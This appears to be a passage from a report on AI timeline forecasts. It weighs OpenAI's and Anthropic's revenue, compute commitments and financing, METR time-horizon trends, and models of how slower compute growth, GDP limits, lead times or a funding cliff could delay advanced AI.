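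OpenAI's revenue figure for November is annualised, meaning it is recent sales scaled up to a full year. For a growing company, this figure is well above actual sales for the year. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, but the company earned $13.1 billion that year.

In the worked forecast, the ratio of spending to revenue determined whether the economic loop brought dates forward. Anthropic's ratio of compute spending to revenue fell from 1.6 in 2025 to less than 0.6 in the first nine months of 2026. OpenAI's fell from about 1.6 in 2024 to 1.2 in 2025, but it may have risen since. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $25 billion in February 2026 and reached $50 billion in the autumn, so spending $50 billion on compute that year would exceed its revenue for the whole year.

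### Who paid Anthropic's compute bill

In 2025, Anthropic had nearly $4.6 billion of revenue and $12.65 billion of operating expenses, including $7.33 billion for compute. Revenue covered 63% of the compute bill if it is counted against compute first, and none if it is counted first against salaries, marketing and other expenses, which totaled $5.3 billion. If revenue is instead divided among all expenses in proportion to their size, it covered 36% of the compute bill, or about $2.7 billion, and investors paid the remaining $4.7 billion or so.

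Some of the investors were also Anthropic's suppliers. Muppidi and Hirsch write in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that Amazon and Google invested billions of dollars through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can later exchange for shares. In September 2026, Anthropic owed $6.2 billion, all of it on notes held by Amazon.

The same two companies' cloud marketplaces also handled 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales, and the companies kept about 16 cents of each dollar, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

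OpenAI's 2025 accounts look similar. Jacobs reports an operating loss of $20.9 billion in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, so sales covered 38% of operating costs.

In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue came to 96% of its operating expenses. By the end of September, it had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz considers the company profitable for the purposes that matter most, citing its positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year.

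Most of the compute goes to research and not to customers. Tom's Hardware derived the following split from the prospectus:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free use of Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Revenue left after serving customers | 12% | 85% |

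Research and training therefore took at least 66% of the compute bill in 2026, up from about half. OpenAI's share was probably similar in 2025, since it paid Microsoft $10.6 billion for research and development that year and its cloud bill was about $16 billion.

The last row of the table matters most for the economic loop. In 2025 Anthropic had almost nothing left for research after paying to serve its customers. A year later it had 85 cents of every dollar of revenue left, or 66 cents after partner fees and marketing. OpenAI was in between in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had $6 billion in revenue between GPT-5's launch in August and the end of the year, and spent $4 billion of it on compute for running its models.

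### Do better models bring in more revenue?

Friar's figures for OpenAI show revenue rising in step with compute, but they aren't enough to settle this, because extra chips also let a company serve more customers with the same models. The shortage of chips has probably made that effect large. Anthropic says customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes paying customers running into usage limits and outages in the spring.

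OpenAI's experience in autumn 2026 is a better test, because it released two models within a few months. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report, describes a surge in sales after GPT-6 launched in September. GPT-6.2 then got a mixed reception, and annualised revenue at the end of November was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below target. People familiar with the matter blamed GPT-6.2 for much of the stall.

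Brand and sales staff change slowly, so they are unlikely to explain both the surge and the stall, but competition might. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and Reuters' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target* mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic had both cut prices on some models.

Anthropic's growth also slowed in the third quarter. Its revenue had grown by 144% from the first quarter to the second. It then grew by 47%, from $11.56 billion to $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models had become less useful relative to OpenAI's, though he also mentions claims that demand is weaker in summer. Both episodes support the earlier point that a company's revenue depends partly on its lead over its competitors.

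Spending by existing customers is stronger evidence that the models themselves have become more valuable. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that for every $100 these customers spent a year earlier, they now spend about $900. Total revenue grew about 13-fold over the same period, so roughly two thirds of the growth came from existing customers spending more, which publicity can't easily explain. However, some of them may have needed time to work out what to do with the models they already had.

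### Does revenue set the budget?

Between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew about 12-fold, while its spending on compute grew less than fivefold. The loop version of the worked forecast fits this badly because spending in that version grows exactly as fast as revenue.

The main reason is that Anthropic buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its compute in summer 2026 reflected what it had expected in 2025. CNA's *Anthropic sees revenue potentially soaring to $34.5 billion in 2027* reports that in February 2025 Anthropic's base case was $12 billion of revenue in 2027. By November 2025 it was projecting $15.2 billion for 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025), but it earned more than twice that in nine months.

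Anthropic had therefore ordered too little compute to meet demand. Its revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. The company then began buying more compute to catch up. ANI's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that it spent $9.9 billion on compute in the third quarter, including $5 billion on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than long-term ones. Revenue per dollar of compute fell to about $1.71.

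Long-term orders responded even more strongly. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had $54.6 billion of commitments it couldn't cancel. The amended prospectus lists purchase and lease commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. The two totals cover slightly different kinds of contract, but that can't account for a 16-fold rise. Over the same period, annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion to $68 billion. Higher sales evidently led to bigger budgets, mostly by raising the company's and its backers' expectations of future sales.

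Expectations can also raise money before the sales arrive. In November 2025, with less than $9 billion of annualised revenue, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt that other companies took on for the project, much of it before Anthropic's revenue took off. The arrangement has two parts:

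- A company set up for the purpose borrows up to $34.5 billion in stages, buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the lenders.
- Five project companies have borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centres. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent these for Anthropic's use, and the rent will repay the loans.

Broadcom, which benefits when more of these chips go into use, agreed to cover most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the first loan if Anthropic stopped paying, and Google gave similar support for the data-centre rents. The largest part of the Broadcom-backed debt pays 5.75% interest. The $4.5 billion without that backing pays 8.5%, partly because its lenders are repaid last. Expected AI revenue made the deal possible, but support from companies with profitable older businesses greatly reduced the cost of borrowing.

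Investors can also lower their expectations. OpenAI planned to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but has since reduced this to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. It has committed to spend about $750 billion on computing by the end of the decade. It had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, so it can keep paying for a while even if sales stay flat. A weak quarter in 2026 will therefore affect its orders for later years much more than its chips in 2027.

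Current AI sales are even smaller relative to what the big cloud companies invest. OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of $17.7 billion in 2025, less than 5% of what the five companies invested. At their latest rates, the two would bring in about $118 billion a year, or 16% of the $755 billion the five are forecast to invest in 2026. The comparison is loose, since the five also earn money from AI in other ways and some of their investment goes to things like warehouses. But Epoch AI notes that capital expenditure now uses up most of the operating profits of the companies leading the expansion, and those profits still come largely from older businesses.

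### Does the money buy chips?

A bigger budget still buys more computing power, but prices have begun to rise. Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly cost of renting a chip had risen by about 30% in 2026, and named OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause. Anthropic's short-term contracts suggest that companies that need chips quickly pay even more.

Better chips have so far made up for this. OpenAI planned to triple its spending on compute in 2026. Outside forecasters expected the electrical capacity of its data centres to grow by a factor of 2.5 to 3, and Epoch AI thinks that would mean about four times the computing power, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

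About $70 billion of Anthropic's compute commitments fall due in the 12 months after September 2026. The company spent roughly $22 billion on compute in the previous 12 months, so existing contracts would triple its compute spending even if sales stopped growing. Anthropic could cancel some of these contracts. For example, it can end its rental of SpaceXAI's chips with 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027. That rental will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery.

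Across the industry, chip sales are growing more slowly than at the start of the boom. Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled in 2023 and have since grown by about 70% a year. The total computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown faster, at 2.5-fold a year, which is the rate used in the worked forecast.

This looks more like the end of a one-off jump than the start of a decline. Capital expenditure by the five cloud companies grew 51% in 2024 and 69% in 2025, and is forecast to grow 98% in 2026. Wachter and Wachter estimate 44% growth for 2027, though no company had issued formal guidance for that year when they wrote. OpenAI and Anthropic still have room to outgrow the industry, since they probably used only 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025.

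### What the investment implies about expectations

Wachter and Wachter infer from these sums what the companies must believe. They argue that companies would not spend $755 billion a year without expecting profits to match, because they would otherwise risk bankruptcy. One can therefore calculate how much productivity would have to rise to make the spending worthwhile.

In their model the AI sector produces

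*Y* = *z*^(1−α) × *K*^α

where *K* is the sector's capital (chips, data centres and so on), *z* is its productivity and α is capital's share of income. Companies keep investing until one more dollar of capital earns just enough to cover the required return *r* and depreciation δ:

α × (*z* / *K*)^(1−α) = *r* + δ

The right-hand side stays the same, so if *z* rises 2.7-fold, *K* must also rise 2.7-fold before further investment stops paying. It is enough to measure how much capital the companies want, without knowing what return investors require.

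Wachter and Wachter treat the $155 billion that the five companies invested in 2022 as the level before the boom, and find that the spending projected for 2027 implies a productivity rise of about 2.7-fold. A rough version of the calculation gives a similar answer. If $155 billion a year was just enough to maintain the capital stock in 2022, and that stock loses 15% to 20% of its value each year, the investment from 2023 to 2027 makes it 2.6 to 3.1 times as large.

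The 2.7 figure applies only to the AI sector. Wachter and Wachter calculate that a jump of this size adds about five percentage points to total GDP between now and 2030, with AI making up 8% of the economy. They then suppose a 50% chance of another equally large jump in each of two years. There is a one-in-four chance of no further jumps and the same chance of two, which would leave AI productivity about 20 times as high as before the boom. Their abstract gives a figure of up to 58 extra percentage points of GDP by 2030, while the introduction gives about 40 for the most extreme scenario.

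The result depends heavily on the figure for 2027, about $1.09 trillion, which is the paper's own estimate from contracts, leases and company statements. If the rough sum stops at 2026, the stock of capital is only 1.8 to 2.1 times as large as in 2022. Some of the spending also reflects higher prices. The paper doesn't adjust for this because it considers inflation small next to the growth in investment. However, part of the $155 billion had nothing to do with AI, so AI capital may have grown by more than the calculation implies.

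A more basic problem is that the method reveals what companies expect, and they could be wrong. Their record since 2025 is mixed. Anthropic's forecast for 2026 was less than a third of what it will earn if its fourth quarter equals its third, so anyone who inferred its prospects from its orders would have been far too pessimistic. OpenAI's target for the fourth quarter of 2026 now looks too optimistic. Stock-market investors seem no surer. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026), an October newspaper report, describes some cutting their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week. After the company went public, its shares fell below the offer price and then climbed to 45% above it.

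Wachter and Wachter compare the boom with telecommunications investment in the late 1990s, which peaked at about 1.5% of US GDP. AI investment was 1.2% of GDP in 2025 and should reach 2.4% in 2026. Applying the same method to telecommunications in 1999 would have correctly shown that companies expected large profits from their networks, but many of those companies went bankrupt.

Companies may also have good reasons to invest that don't involve higher productivity. Axios points out that an AI company with too little capacity loses customers to competitors, while one with too much only damages its profit margins. If several companies each build enough to win the same customers, their total investment will be too large for the market, even if each company is acting sensibly. The model can't represent this because it treats the AI sector as a single investor.

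The 2.7 is therefore best read as a measure of the companies' optimism. It is of limited use for forecasting AI because the companies base that optimism on the same trends in capability and revenue that forecasters use. Counting it as separate evidence would give those trends too much weight.

### Extrapolating revenue to a date

Some forecasters ignore compute and extend the revenue trend to a level that AI companies could reach only with extraordinarily capable systems. One such forecast, from early 2026, starts from Anthropic's revenue, which had grown about tenfold a year for three years and stood at about $10 billion, annualised, at the end of 2025. Its premise is that the leading company will probably be earning between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year when advanced AI arrives. On the existing trend, Anthropic would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $10 trillion at the end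 of 2028, so advanced AI should arrive between those dates.

Advanced AI here means AI systems whose disappearance would slow AI research more than the disappearance of the human researchers would. The upper limit comes from the size of the world economy. If one company earned about a tenth of today's world output, the whole AI industry would probably earn more than half of that output. It is hard to see how AI could earn that much without being able to do most kinds of work.

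A slower version uses the industry as a whole, which has grown about threefold a year. At that rate, AI revenue would make up most of the world economy in the early 2030s.

Revenue in 2026 has so far kept up with the faster version. Tenfold growth over the year from $10 billion would have brought annualised revenue to about $42 billion by mid-August, and Anthropic's third-quarter sales were equivalent to $68 billion a year. Revenue has to grow by about 30% a quarter to reach $100 billion by the end of December, and it grew by 47% even in the disappointing third quarter.

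But growth of 47% a quarter is only 4.6-fold a year. The table projects the latest figures forward at four growth rates. For the industry, it starts from OpenAI and Anthropic's combined $118 billion and sets the target at half of today's world output, or about $55 trillion.

| Yearly growth | Anthropic earns $10 trillion a year | OpenAI and Anthropic earn half of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | late 2028 | mid-2029 |
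| 4.6-fold | late 2029 | late 2030 |
| 3-fold | early 2031 | mid-2032 |
| 1.5-fold | late 2038 | end of 2041 |

The last row uses the pace that OpenAI projected in 2025 for the rest of the decade, according to Heninger. In the 2026 figures, revenue has met or exceeded the trend that each of the two published versions assumes. The range of dates is still wide, and it depends almost entirely on a growth rate that has changed a lot from quarter to quarter.

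Critics have objected that the argument is circular. If no company can earn $10 trillion without advanced AI, then anyone who forecasts $10 trillion has already assumed that advanced AI will arrive. Someone who thinks it is 20 years away will conclude that the trend must break. Defenders answer that revenue growth measures how quickly AI is becoming useful, whatever the end point is called. They have a point, but the growth is only evidence about the near future, and the disagreement is about whether revenue will continue to grow another hundredfold.

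Few companies keep growing this fast for long, and those that do can stop suddenly, as Zoom and Moderna did after the pandemic. Anthropic's growth also relies on relatively few customers. Five of them provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many customers can leave at any time.

However, people have declared this market saturated too early before. Tangermann's *ChatGPT Is Already Stalling Out on New Subscribers* reported in October 2025 that European spending on ChatGPT hadn't grown since May. Within a year, OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached $50 billion. The stall in late 2026 is more worrying because it covers all of OpenAI's business, but it has lasted only two months.

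Compute sets a firmer limit on revenue growth. Anthropic's computing power can perhaps triple or quadruple in a year, so for revenue to grow tenfold, each unit of compute must bring in about three times as much. Anthropic managed that in 2025 and early 2026, partly by raising its margins. It could do so again by moving chips from research to customers, but only once. Serving paying customers already takes up to 27% of its compute bill, so even giving them all of its compute would raise sales less than fourfold.

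The industry-wide version is more trustworthy because a single company can also grow by taking market share. If Anthropic kept growing tenfold, it would earn $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, several times as much as OpenAI expects to earn. Some of that would have to come from customers who now pay its competitors, and that part would not be evidence of how capable AI had become.

As Quiggin's question about demand implies, revenue can also fall behind capability when prices drop. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, so a customer has to give it two thirds more work for Anthropic to earn the same amount. If competition forces prices close to costs, AI could transform the economy while its makers earn relatively little. Conversely, AI only slightly better than today's might earn trillions of dollars after businesses have spent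 a decade building it into everything they do. High revenue is therefore convincing evidence of advanced AI only if it arrives too quickly to be explained by gradual adoption.

Accounting differences matter much less. Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) warns that Anthropic's reported revenue looks inflated compared with that of companies that report net revenue. Anthropic paid cloud marketplaces about $350 million in fees in 2025, or 8% of its revenue. If revenue grows tenfold a year, subtracting those fees would move the forecast date by about two weeks.

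## Forecasts in which growth in compute spending slows

Spending on AI compute can't keep multiplying every year, so a forecast that reaches into the 2030s has to account for slower growth. In November 2025, Whitfill and colleagues worked out how a slowdown would affect METR's time horizon. They conclude that slower growth in compute also slows algorithmic progress, which many forecasters extrapolate as a separate trend.

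### How a compute slowdown reaches algorithms

In their model, the time horizon *H* depends on effective compute, which is algorithmic efficiency *A* times training compute *C*:

*H* = constant × (*A* × *C*)^γ

Algorithms follow the research equation given earlier, with experimental compute *E* as the only input. The effect of a slowdown follows in three steps:

1. The time horizon grows at γ times the sum of the growth rates of *A* and *C*.
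2. When *E* starts growing more slowly, algorithms at first improve at their old pace. Ideas keep getting harder to find, however, and experiments no longer grow fast enough to compensate. Growth in *A* falls until it equals *r* times the growth in *E*, where *r* is the return to research.
3. Training and experiments each take a constant share of research compute, so *C* and *E* both grow at the same rate, *g*. The time horizon then grows at γ(1 + *r*)*g*.

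Since γ and *r* are constants, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. The table compares this result with a forecast in which algorithmic progress follows its own trend. It starts from METR's seven-month doubling time for 2019 to 2025 and uses a return to research of 0.95, an estimate for OpenAI that Whitfill and colleagues cite.

| Growth in compute | Doubling time if algorithms slow too | Doubling time if algorithms stay on trend |
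|---|---|---|
| Old trend | 7 months | 7 months |
| Half the old trend | 14 months | 9 months |
| A quarter of the old trend | 28 months | 11 months |
| None | no steady growth | 14 months |

The result depends on γ staying the same as compute grows. Whitfill and colleagues infer that it was constant up to 2025 because compute and the time horizon both grew at steady rates. They also checked two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share their algorithms but differ in training compute. A single value of γ, about 0.45, fitted both families well over four orders of magnitude. However, the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models, and most of the time horizons were inferred from other benchmarks.

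Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Extending a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. The best models had already passed 30 minutes by early 2025, so the historical data may also exaggerate what a given increase in compute will achieve at longer horizons.

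### The projected delays

Whitfill and colleagues compare two paths for compute. One assumes that OpenAI's compute keeps growing as it did from 2018 to 2025. The other follows the company's own spending projection to 2030 and then keeps the final year's growth rate, assuming that computing power per dollar improves as it did before. The two paths are similar until about 2028, when growth on the projected path slows.

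| Milestone | Delay compared with the trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% success, with γ falling as compute grows | 7 years |

Harder milestones slip further because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. If growth halved at the start of 2028, a milestone due a year later would slip by one year, and one due four years later would slip by four. For a milestone due in 2029 to slip by four years, growth would have to fall to perhaps a quarter of its old pace.

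The last row uses a version of the model that allows for the levelling-off in the Llama and Qwen data. In that version, each further gain needs a larger increase in compute, which takes longer when compute is growing slowly. Whitfill and colleagues describe the whole scenario as mainly illustrative, and the result for the same milestone is two years or seven, depending on the shape of one curve.

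### If AI labour can replace experiments

Research labour has no effect on algorithms in the main version of this model. An appendix adds human researchers, gives labour two thirds of the weight in research, and assumes OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cuts growth in the time horizon by about 45%, compared with the 50% in the main version.

AI could make the research workforce grow much faster than 1.6-fold. If the workforce grew tenfold a year regardless of compute growth, the same equations imply that halving compute growth would cut growth in the time horizon by only a little over a quarter. That estimate probably understates the effect of a slowdown, because AI researchers also need chips to run on. But if AI researchers could replace experiments well enough to start a runaway research loop, progress would no longer depend on compute growth. Whitfill and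 colleagues say their model applies only until such a loop begins.

Evidence from late 2026 suggests that labour can replace some experimental compute. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that more research labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic without running into a shortage of compute, and that this rules out the strongest views about compute bottlenecks. Davidson still finds it plausible that compute will become a bottleneck later. METR saw no sign of one approaching, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

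Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, doubts that labour did so much of the work. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them more compute as well. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

and concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, compared with METR's 80%. The argument relies on what Anthropic had reason to do, but the company's accounts are consistent with it. Spending on training, research and internal use rose almost fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026.

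In Tadepalli's equation, a company with half the research compute it had planned would need 1.8 times as much labour to keep up its pace. Compute would still matter a great deal, but slower growth in compute would slow progress less than Whitfill and colleagues project.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) contains a rough measure of this trade-off. Researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's compute to keep their coding agents for three months. With Tadepalli's exponents, losing that much compute would slow research by about 15%. In a separate question, they said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, which would slow research by about 25%. Both answers imply that the agents speed up research by far less than the twofold figure for Anthropic, though the researchers may have judged these trades poorly because they have never had to make them.

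### METR's faster trend

The seven-month doubling time is now out of date. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November 2026, which is tenfold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold on the old trend. Growth had already begun to speed up before then. METR (2026) reported in January that the doubling time was 196 days for 2019 to 2025 but about 131 days from 2023 onwards.

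In the data that Whitfill and colleagues used, OpenAI's compute and time horizon grew at nearly the same rate. To explain the acceleration, their model would therefore need compute to be growing about tenfold a year now. Spending is growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, and each dollar buys 49% more computing power every year, so the two companies' compute is growing 4.5-fold to sixfold a year. That explains roughly a quarter to a half of the acceleration. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam mentions a similar finding by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration.

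Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error on tasks, may explain some of the rest. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending and companies could no longer expand it much faster than their total compute. The slowdown had not happened by November.

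The doubling time of METR's time horizon seems fairly robust. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long each task takes people, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The time horizons are less certain, because a plausible systematic error in the estimates of human task times could make them too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

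Comparisons between years are also difficult because METR has changed its tasks. In March 2026, Ajeya Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the longest measured horizon a month earlier had been about five hours, and that the old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. By November, the best public models had reached 27 hours, but on a new and harder set of tasks. METR had warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the old set.

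Naam mainly objects that METR's tasks are much tidier than real work. In the latest comparison, the gap between time horizons on benchmarks and on real research tasks, measured at 80% success, was 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google. Naam also finds that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend.

The same company's figures show rapid growth at lower success rates. Between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so the task length they could handle at a fixed success rate more than doubled in seven months. The benchmark clearly overstates how long a task AI can complete in a real laboratory, but it may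 not overstate the rate of improvement by much.

The faster trend makes some of the projected delays irrelevant. A working month is about 167 hours, roughly six times the current horizon. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach it in autumn 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins in about 2028. The slowdown could still delay the same milestone at 80% success, as well as anything that requires much longer horizons.

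### The ceiling set by GDP

OpenAI's projection was one company's plan, which it can change. The size of the economy sets a firmer limit, because AI spending can't grow faster than GDP indefinitely.

If spending grows by a factor *s* each year and GDP by a factor *y*, spending as a share of GDP reaches a given ceiling after

ln(ceiling / current share) / ln(*s* / *y*) years.

The table starts from the $755 billion that the five largest cloud companies are forecast to invest in 2026. This is about 2.5% of US GDP, which The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* puts at $30 trillion. The table assumes that GDP grows by 5% a year, including inflation, and uses three growth rates for spending: a doubling each year, close to the forecast for 2026; 70%, as in 2025; and 44%, Wachter and Wachter's estimate for 2027.

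| Ceiling, share of US GDP | Spending doubles yearly | Spending grows 70% a year | Spending grows 44% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1 years | 1.4 years | 2.2 years |
| 10% | 2.1 years | 2.9 years | 4.4 years |
| 20% | 3.2 years | 4.3 years | 6.6 years |

A ceiling of 10% of US GDP is already generous, because AI spending at that level would absorb more than half of US private investment. *Finance and AI Timelines*, a 2025 post, equates half a trillion dollars with about 10% of US private investment, which puts the total at about 17% of GDP. Raising the ceiling from 5% to 20% postpones the limit by only about two years if spending doubles annually, and measuring spending against world output, about $110 trillion, postpones it by another two.

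Compute would keep growing after spending reached the ceiling, because chips would still get cheaper. If spending doubles each year and computing power per dollar rises 49%, compute triples each year. At the ceiling, spending grows 5% a year and compute grows 56%. That is 41% of the earlier rate in logarithmic terms, so a doubling time of 3.6 months in Whitfill and colleagues' model would lengthen to about nine months.

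AI can relax this limit by raising GDP, which is how growth feeds back into investment in *GATE*. The effect is modest unless GDP grows extraordinarily fast. If GDP grew by 20% a year, spending at the ceiling would also grow by 20%, and compute would grow at 53% of its earlier rate instead of 41%. Spending could keep doubling every year only if GDP did too.

AI's measured effect on GDP has so far been small. The Overshoot estimates that US GDP was 0.2% to 0.3% larger in the second quarter of 2025 than it would have been if spending on data centres, computers and communications equipment had stayed on its earlier trend. Most of that increase reflects the building boom, which will permanently raise the ceiling on compute spending only if the finished data centres produce something valuable.

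Basil Halperin, one of the economists behind the innovation network model, has a paper on the subject called *Running out of GDP*, but it doesn't appear to have been published by early December 2026. RePEc's index of Halperin's work includes the innovation network paper and *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

### Longer lead times

Growth in compute spending could slow well before AI spending reaches any such share of GDP. Epoch AI argues that larger expansions take longer to prepare because they need things that nobody can rent or buy ready-made.

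| Main constraint | A company's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | about 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

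Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time for an expansion. Because the returns are so uncertain, Epoch AI expects investors to pay for one expansion and see what the resulting products earn before paying for the next. Each round of investment then takes longer than the last, which slows growth. Long lead times wouldn't have this effect if companies could order several expansions at once.

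Epoch AI applies this to OpenAI, which had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and was expanding it 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, OpenAI would own a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030. Growing lead times move the date to about 2035. The delay is that long, even though the expansion is less than a hundredfold, because the extra waiting accumulates. For example, if the first 2.2-fold expansion takes a year and each later one takes four months longer than the one before, OpenAI reaches a trillion dollars after a little over nine years, close to Epoch AI's date.

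The figure of one year per tenfold increase is rough. Elsewhere in the article, Epoch AI gives it as eight months and says that four months is plausible. Builders can also move faster than usual. xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one or two years is more typical. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and governments could pay for a crash programme. The argument also concerns a company's total compute, and Epoch AI thought training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if companies devoted a larger share of their chips to them.

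Investors have been less willing to wait than Epoch AI expected. Anthropic's compute commitments grew 16-fold in less than a year, to about $895 billion, so the company and its suppliers are not waiting to see what each expansion earns before they agree to the next. OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending in 2026, well above the 2.2-fold pace in Epoch AI's example. However, Anthropic's shortage of chips in 2026 showed that the physical delays are real.

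### The dispute over a funding cliff

The GDP ceiling and longer lead times would both slow spending gradually, but some critics of short timelines expect investors to withdraw suddenly. The post *Finance and AI Timelines* argues that investors will tolerate losses only until a recession or a fall in the stock market. AI companies would then have to move staff and chips into products that make money, such as customer-service agents. The post argues that this would slow progress, because an AI system that does research earns nothing until it leads to much more advanced AI. It predicted this shift within 12 to 18 months.

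Another critic argued in 2025 that a small difference in how difficult advanced AI is to build could therefore cause a very long delay. Superhuman coding AI might arrive in 2027 if spending can keep growing just long enough to produce it. If it needs another year of growth, the money might run out first, and advanced AI might not arrive until the mid-2030s. The critic calculated that, at the growth rates assumed in *AI 2027*, OpenAI's research budget would reach $183 billion in 2028, more than all the venture capital invested in business software worldwide in 2024.

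Whitfill and colleagues' model can be used to estimate roughly how severe such a cliff would have to be. If spending stopped growing, compute would grow only as chips got cheaper. With the figures from the worked forecast, growth would fall to about a quarter of the trend, so a year's worth of progress would take about four years. If spending stopped growing at the start of 2027, AI that had been due at the start of 2028 would arrive around the end of 2030. A delay until the mid-2030s would require AI to be about two years short of the goal when spending stopped growing, or spending to fall outright.

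One of the *AI 2027* forecasters replied that the drop would be less steep. The forecaster argued that if advanced AI were close in 2027, the systems already on sale would be very useful, and their revenue would keep investment growing, though perhaps more slowly. The critic answered that investors care about profit and mostly don't believe in artificial general intelligence, so unprofitable progress toward it wouldn't persuade them.

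Other replies were that Google and other profitable technology companies can fund AI from their existing businesses, and that governments might step in if they feared losing a race. An AI company could also cut its research budget without losing many customers if its rivals had to do the same. Being able to make such cuts makes bankruptcy less likely, but the cuts would still slow progress.

AI investment has held up better than the early cliff forecasts predicted. *Finance and AI Timelines* found the financial side of *AI 2027* somewhat unrealistic. In that scenario, by about spring 2026 OpenAI was worth $1 trillion and data-centre investment had reached half a trillion dollars a year, while OpenAI's revenue was only $26 billion. OpenAI's actual annualised revenue was about that level in early 2026, and by late in the year it was seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The five cloud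 companies alone are forecast to invest about 50% more in 2026 than the scenario's figure. A chart from Vanguard, the investment company, shows AI investment rising faster than was forecast in December 2025 and more steeply than in most earlier investment booms.

*The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI* (Storm, 2025) made a stronger prediction, that the scaling strategy must fail and the data-centre bubble will burst. One of the obstacles it lists is the industry's plan to invest $5 trillion in data centres between 2026 and 2030. On Wachter and Wachter's estimate for 2027, the five cloud companies would invest slightly more than $5 trillion over that period even if their spending stopped growing after 2027. The plan was therefore less far-fetched than it looked, but this doesn't refute Storm's prediction, because a bubble can grow for several years before it bursts.

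Evidence from the companies that develop AI supports the reply about revenue. Anthropic's sales covered little more than a third of its operating expenses in 2025 and 96% in the first nine months of 2026. Its models were far from automating all cognitive work, so revenue arrived earlier than the reply required. The claim that research ability earns nothing also looks wrong, because customers pay for the coding skills that speed up AI research.

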